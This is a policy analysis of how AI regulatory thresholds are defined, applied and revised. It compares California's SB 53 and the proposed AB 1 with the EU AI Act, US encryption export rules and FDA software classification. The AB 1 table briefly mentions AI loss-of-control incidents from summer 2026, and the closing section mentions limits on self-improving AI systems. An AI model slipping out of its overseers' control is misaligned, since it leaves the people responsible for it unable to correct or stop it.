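Revenue is a poor measure of a young AI company. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product. Such a company could train a model above 10^26 operations and have to file only SB 53's basic reports. A spending trigger would cover it, because a company cannot train large models without spending money.

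Neither trigger catches a small laboratory that builds a strong model on a small budget. Bommasani and colleagues were wary of general developer-level thresholds, such as the number of employees, partly because small AI teams can build influential models. Ball and Ramakrishnan can reply that the most capable models have come from companies with enormous budgets, which was true in 2025 and is still largely true. But distillation and better methods are making it cheaper to build the exceptions, and a firm-based rule doesn't cover a strong model from a firm below the threshold. Covering such models would require a capability test or a power for officials to designate individual developers.

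SB 53's affiliate clause works well for ordinary subsidiaries. It counts companies that control the developer, that the developer controls, or that share a controlling owner with it, so a corporate group cannot avoid the rules by moving its AI work into a shell company. Minority investors are harder to cover because they can supply most of a laboratory's money and chips without legally controlling it.

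Rules aimed at the developer fit state-backed developers worst. The Technology Innovation Institute, which trained the open model Falcon 180B, is a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, and revenue is a poor measure of a publicly funded organisation. A spending test fits better in principle, but a foreign government need not disclose what it spends. California can fine such a developer only if it has some presence within the state's jurisdiction.

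The large firm with harmless models is the easiest case under SB 53, because the compute condition excludes it. A trigger based only on spending would drop that condition, so drafters would have to define "AI research and development" in a way that excludes self-driving software and advertising systems but still covers a laboratory that describes its language model as one of those. However, the compute condition also exempts any company that keeps every model below 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue, and Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 suggests that a company can do a good deal of frontier work below that threshold.

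### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics say big AI companies ask for regulation because it will hold back smaller rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". There is precedent for this, as established firms in many industries have supported licences that newcomers could not afford.

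A high size threshold answers the simplest form of the charge that regulation favours incumbents, because only big companies bear the rule's costs. A $500 million threshold gives start-ups an advantage, and gives a growing company a small reason to delay a sale. Licensing requirements and rules that apply to every model above a low compute threshold are easier to criticise on this ground.

Size thresholds do less to prevent a slower kind of capture. An agency that supervises five or six companies will meet the same people every month, depend on them for information and hire from them. Those companies can shape the standards that newcomers must meet when they grow. The FDA took advice from its Pre-Cert participants on how to appraise companies like them, and the White House showed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a draft of its framework before smaller laboratories saw anything.

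Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is more exposed to industry influence than a numerical rule that anyone can check, because judging a company's whole conduct takes discretion. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also propose a non-profit body to oversee the auditors under government-approved standards, and they want auditors paid in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Officials who supervise AI companies directly would need similar limits on moving to jobs at those companies.

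## Who classifies a product, and how the boundary is moved

Even an exact definition doesn't settle who decides whether a product meets it, or who may rewrite it. In all three regimes the maker normally decides first, and officials see the product later or never. The regimes differ in what the maker has to file and in what happens if officials don't reply.

### Encryption: a spreadsheet or a 30-day wait

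American exporters ship most encryption under a licence exception called ENC. The rule, BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, lets exporters classify most products themselves and ship them immediately. They must file a formal classification request for other products, including fast network equipment, unpublished source code, products customised for governments and tools for attacking networks.

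Strong encryption alone rarely requires a firm to file a classification request. Suppose a firm makes a VPN gateway, a box that encrypts an office's traffic, using standard 128-bit encryption. If the gateway handles 200 megabits of encrypted traffic a second, the firm can classify the product itself. At 250 megabits or more, the gateway counts as network infrastructure, and the firm must send officials a technical questionnaire. One reviewer works at Fort Meade in Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. The firm can then ship immediately to a list of mostly allied countries. For other countries it must wait 30 days, and can then sell to private customers and some government ones unless the bureau has objected.

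The wait can last longer than 30 days because the bureau can put a request on hold for any reason it considers necessary for an accurate classification, and time on hold doesn't count. After the 30 days, it can still ask for more information, and can suspend the firm's use of the exception if the firm doesn't answer within 14 days.

For products that exporters classify themselves, officials receive only a yearly spreadsheet. According to BIS's *Annual self-classification*, it has twelve columns, six of which identify the product by details such as its name, model and control code. No column describes how the encryption works. The spreadsheet is due on 1 February for the previous calendar year, so officials can learn of a product as late as 13 months after its first export. Makers of most mass-market products file nothing. Distributors can rely on the manufacturer's classification, so a manufacturer's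 mistake can pass down the supply chain.

BIS moved from review to reporting in steps. In 2010 it ended the 30-day review and the twice-yearly sales reports for less sensitive products, and in 2016 it dropped the registration that had replaced the review. It gave up the chance to stop these products before they shipped, and kept review for the few types that concerned it most.

Official figures on classification requests are sparse. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* says the bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, with an average wait of 62 days, but its main text has no count of classification requests. *Export enforcement measures see big jump* gives one for an earlier year, when the bureau processed 3,317 requests for goods of all kinds and 41,446 licence applications. The bureau's rules set a 14-day limit for answering an ordinary classification request,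 according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions*. The Export Law Blog once asked the bureau to publish the actual times, and suspected that they would look worse than the times for licences.

### Medical software: decide first, hear later

The maker of a health app decides for itself whether the app is a medical device. If it concludes that the app is not one, it files nothing, so the FDA does not know how many products rely on the exemptions for wellness or decision support.

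A manufacturer unsure how its product is classified can send the FDA a written request under section 513(g) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, though one that expects an unwelcome answer has good reason not to ask. The request costs several thousand dollars, and the agency has 60 days to state which class the product falls into and which requirements apply. The answer is based on the firm's own description of the product and does not authorise its sale.

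Makers that don't ask the FDA whether a product is a device may learn its view only after the product is on sale. The FDA sent WHOOP a warning letter about its blood pressure readings in July 2025 and closed the case in June 2026. In between, the company and the agency disagreed about whether the feature was a device. A warning letter does not by itself force a product off the market, because the FDA generally has to go to court to do that. The FDA publishes its warning letters, so other firms can read its reasons, but the bureau has to keep its answers to classification requests confidential, so each exporter learns only about its own product.

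### Frontier AI: notify in Europe, decide alone in California

The EU's two-week deadline for notifying the Commission starts when a model's training compute crosses 10^25 operations, or earlier if the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the model is still presumed to pose one unless the Commission accepts the argument. A developer whose model stays below the threshold doesn't have to notify anyone.

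In California no official decides whether SB 53 covers a developer. The National Law Review advises companies to run their own "threshold analysis". The state learns the result indirectly, because large frontier developers must regularly send the emergency services office a summary of the risks from using their models internally. A company that concludes it is below the threshold sends nothing, even if its calculation is wrong or dishonest. The Attorney General can sue later, but first needs a reason to suspect the company. Outside estimates of compute can be wrong, and they were too high for most of Anthropic's 2026 models until the company corrected them.

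New York City lets employers judge whether its rule on automated hiring tools applies to them. Since 2023 they have had to publish bias audits of these tools, but only if the tool plays a large enough part in the decision. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law and how many had decided that it did not apply to them.

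*Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. According to the Governor's office, one new state law sets up independent organisations to assess AI models, and another creates a register of AI auditors. The office says these bodies will examine safety and compliance, so they would help determine which companies are covered only if someone also asked them to check a developer's compute total.

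The regimes also differ in what happens when the regulator doesn't answer. If the bureau doesn't answer an encryption request within 30 days, the exporter may go ahead. A maker can't sell its product while the FDA has yet to answer its 510(k) submission. In the EU, the presumption of systemic risk stays in place if the regulator doesn't answer. California has no such request process.

### Who may change the definition

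Most encryption definitions start with the Wassenaar states, which agree on a common list and must then each amend their own law. This keeps competing exporters in different countries under similar rules, but the list changes only by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a change. In 2024 the United States and several allies introduced matching controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment outside the arrangement.

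The Bureau of Industry and Security can rewrite the American rules alone. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts it from the usual duty to take public comments first, although it often invites them. The bureau's speed varies. In June 2026, it imposed a licence requirement on two Claude models and withdrew it 18 days later. But after the Wassenaar states corrected their definition of intrusion software in December 2017, the bureau did not publish a rule using the corrected definition until October 2021.

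The FDA cannot change the statutory definition of a device, but it can change its guidance on what the words mean. It has published four readings of the decision-support exemption under the same statute. The agency normally issues a draft and takes comments, a step it skipped in January 2026. A company that challenges a reading in court has a better chance than it used to, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on ambiguous statutes.

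The EU's AI Act directs the Commission to amend the 10^25 compute threshold, and to add benchmarks, when technical progress makes this necessary. The Commission does so by a delegated act, a binding amendment made under power the EU's legislators gave it. The Parliament or the Council can block the act within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can also revise the criteria in Annex XIII for designating smaller models, but it cannot replace the test of high-impact capabilities. The threshold was still 10^25 in late 2026, two years after DeepSeek-V3 outscored the original GPT-4 with compute about a third of the threshold.

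California considered giving similar powers to state officials and twice decided against it. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have had the Government Operations Agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, starting by 1 January 2027, with the approval of a new board. If the agency did nothing, the definition in the statute would have stayed in force. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. The 2025 draft of SB 53 gave the power to the Attorney General, but legislators replaced that power with a yearly report.

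### California's yearly review

Section 22757.14 of the state's Business and Professions Code, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, gives the job to the Department of Technology. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend whether and how to update three definitions. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced ones. The department has to take into account:

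- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, aligning with any definition in a federal law or regulation as far as the California law's purposes allow
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will cover it, the earlier the better
- how simple it is to work out who is covered
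- whether people other than the developer can verify the answer.

The last three criteria favour compute over a capability test, mainly because a developer can estimate compute before there is a model to test. But under the section, the definitions should also cover the models at the frontier, and Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure showed that the compute threshold had missed several. The department therefore has to choose between a convenient test and one that covers the right models, and the section doesn't rank the two.

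Aligning with federal rules may not help much. The nearest federal definition, the "covered frontier model" of the June 2026 executive order, fails the last criterion because its threshold is classified. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its starting threshold of 10^26 operations, the alignment clause would push the department towards keeping its current threshold.

The list of definitions also leaves out "critical safety incident", the one that kept the Hugging Face break-in outside the law.

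As of August 2026, the state's registry entry, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report filed. The California Department of Technology said it would consider only public input that arrived before 1 June 2026, a day before President Trump signed the executive order, about six weeks before the break-in and six months before Anthropic's disclosure. The section requires the department to assess recent evidence, so it can take these events into account, but the public comments on its file will not cover them.

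The recommendations that Newsom announced in November 2026 come from a different exercise, which the governor had ordered separately. Among other things, they would let the state order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Legislators then moved before the department's deadline. On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would change several of SB 53's definitions:

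| Definition | SB 53 | AB 1, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Critical safety incident | Mostly limited to events that cause death, injury or catastrophic damage | Also covers loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026 |

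The compute figure comes from *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that endorses the bill. The other changes come from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Like Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed trigger, the spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with no sales. It does less well on the department's criteria, because outsiders can often find a company's revenue but few companies publish what they spend on research, let alone on "frontier" research, and someone will have to define "frontier".

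A bill that passes in 2027 would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2028, 27 months after Newsom signed SB 53. At the rate of progress Epoch AI estimated, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about tenfold in that time, so AB 1's tenfold lower threshold would start out covering roughly the same abilities as SB 53's did when he signed it. At the slow end of Epoch's range, the compute needed would fall only about fourfold.

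### How long past revisions took

| Boundary | Starting event | What followed | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-bit limit on exported encryption | French students publicly recover a 40-bit key, August 1995 | Limits largely lifted, January 2000 | 4 years 5 months |
| Encryption in printers and games | Wassenaar states agree on an exclusion, December 2009 | American rule, June 2010 | 6 months |
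| Intrusion software | First Wassenaar definition, December 2013 | Corrected definition, December 2017 | 4 years |
| Decision-support software | Cures Act, December 2016 | Final guidance, September 2022 | 5 years 9 months |
| Blood pressure wearables | Warning letter to WHOOP, July 2025 | Looser guidance, January 2026 | 6 months |
| US reporting line of 10^26 | Executive order, October 2023 | Revoked, January 2025 | 15 months |
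| AI Diffusion Rule | Published, January 2025 | Repealed, November 2026 | 22 months |
| EU line of 10^25 | AI Act in force, August 2024 | Unchanged in late 2026 | Over 2 years so far |
| California line of 10^26 | SB 53 signed, September 2025 | Unchanged, with AB 1 proposed | 14 months so far |

Formal procedure explains few of these intervals. The Clinton administration could have lifted the 40-bit limit without a new statute, and the FDA could have finished its guidance without anyone's vote. Both took years because the government was still arguing, with industry or internally, about the rule's purpose. The two changes that took six months loosened rules, and the affected companies wanted them. The American AI rules that disappeared did so after a change of president, before anyone had much evidence of how well their thresholds worked.

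### Fast changes and quiet ones

Delay matters more with a compute threshold than it did with most of the older tests. Suppose a threshold stayed fixed for 53 months, the time between the French students' result and the rules of January 2000. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halved every eight months, then by the end of that period, matching a model that was exactly at the threshold at the start would take only about a hundredth of the compute.

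Companies still need some stability. AI developers reserve chips long before a training run, and changing a compute threshold mid-run could impose duties they had not planned for. Medical software firms that had redesigned their products to show several options, as the 2022 guidance asked, found in 2026 that many could have kept a single recommendation. A transition period can reduce some of this disruption. When the bureau introduced self-classification on 25 June 2010, exporters had until 24 August to file the new registration under the Code of Federal Regulations. A revised compute threshold could likewise apply only to training that begins some months after the announcement.

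It is harder to guard against a regulator that changes its reach without much notice, especially one that narrows it. If the FDA reads the device definition too broadly and acts against a company, the company can challenge that reading in court. If the agency announces that it will not enforce the rules against a type of product, the patients who might be hurt have almost no way to object, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that decisions not to enforce are presumed unreviewable. The FDA made such an announcement in 2026 for software that gives a single recommendation. Secret thresholds make quiet change easier still. The NSA could raise or lower its hacking benchmark, and only the developers that asked about a model might notice.

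Legislating in public doesn't guarantee much scrutiny. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the concessions the bill's backers had made since the summer to meet objections, including raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and limiting some categories of incident to events that cause actual harm. The latest amendments went into print less than a week before the hearing of 11 September, and the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The narrower incident categories are a large part of why the state had no report of the Hugging Face break-in ten months later.

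California's review makes its reasoning public, since the department reports to the legislature and may publish every comment with the sender's name, but legislators can ignore it. A power to change the threshold by regulation, as in SB 1047 or the EU's AI Act, avoids this problem and still lets the legislature decide the rule's purpose. But it also lets a lenient administration raise the threshold as easily as a strict one can lower it, and the EU's veto helps only if the Parliament or the Council uses it.

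Some California legislators now want to give officials much more discretion. State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would limit the computing power that developers can devote to AI systems that improve themselves. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the emergency services office could also restrict the release of models. Mowshowitz writes that the government would decide how the limits change over time, and supports the bill on the grounds that the danger is now urgent. Mowshowitz adds that a year earlier, the worry that officials would implement such a bill poorly or too aggressively would have ruled out an endorsement.
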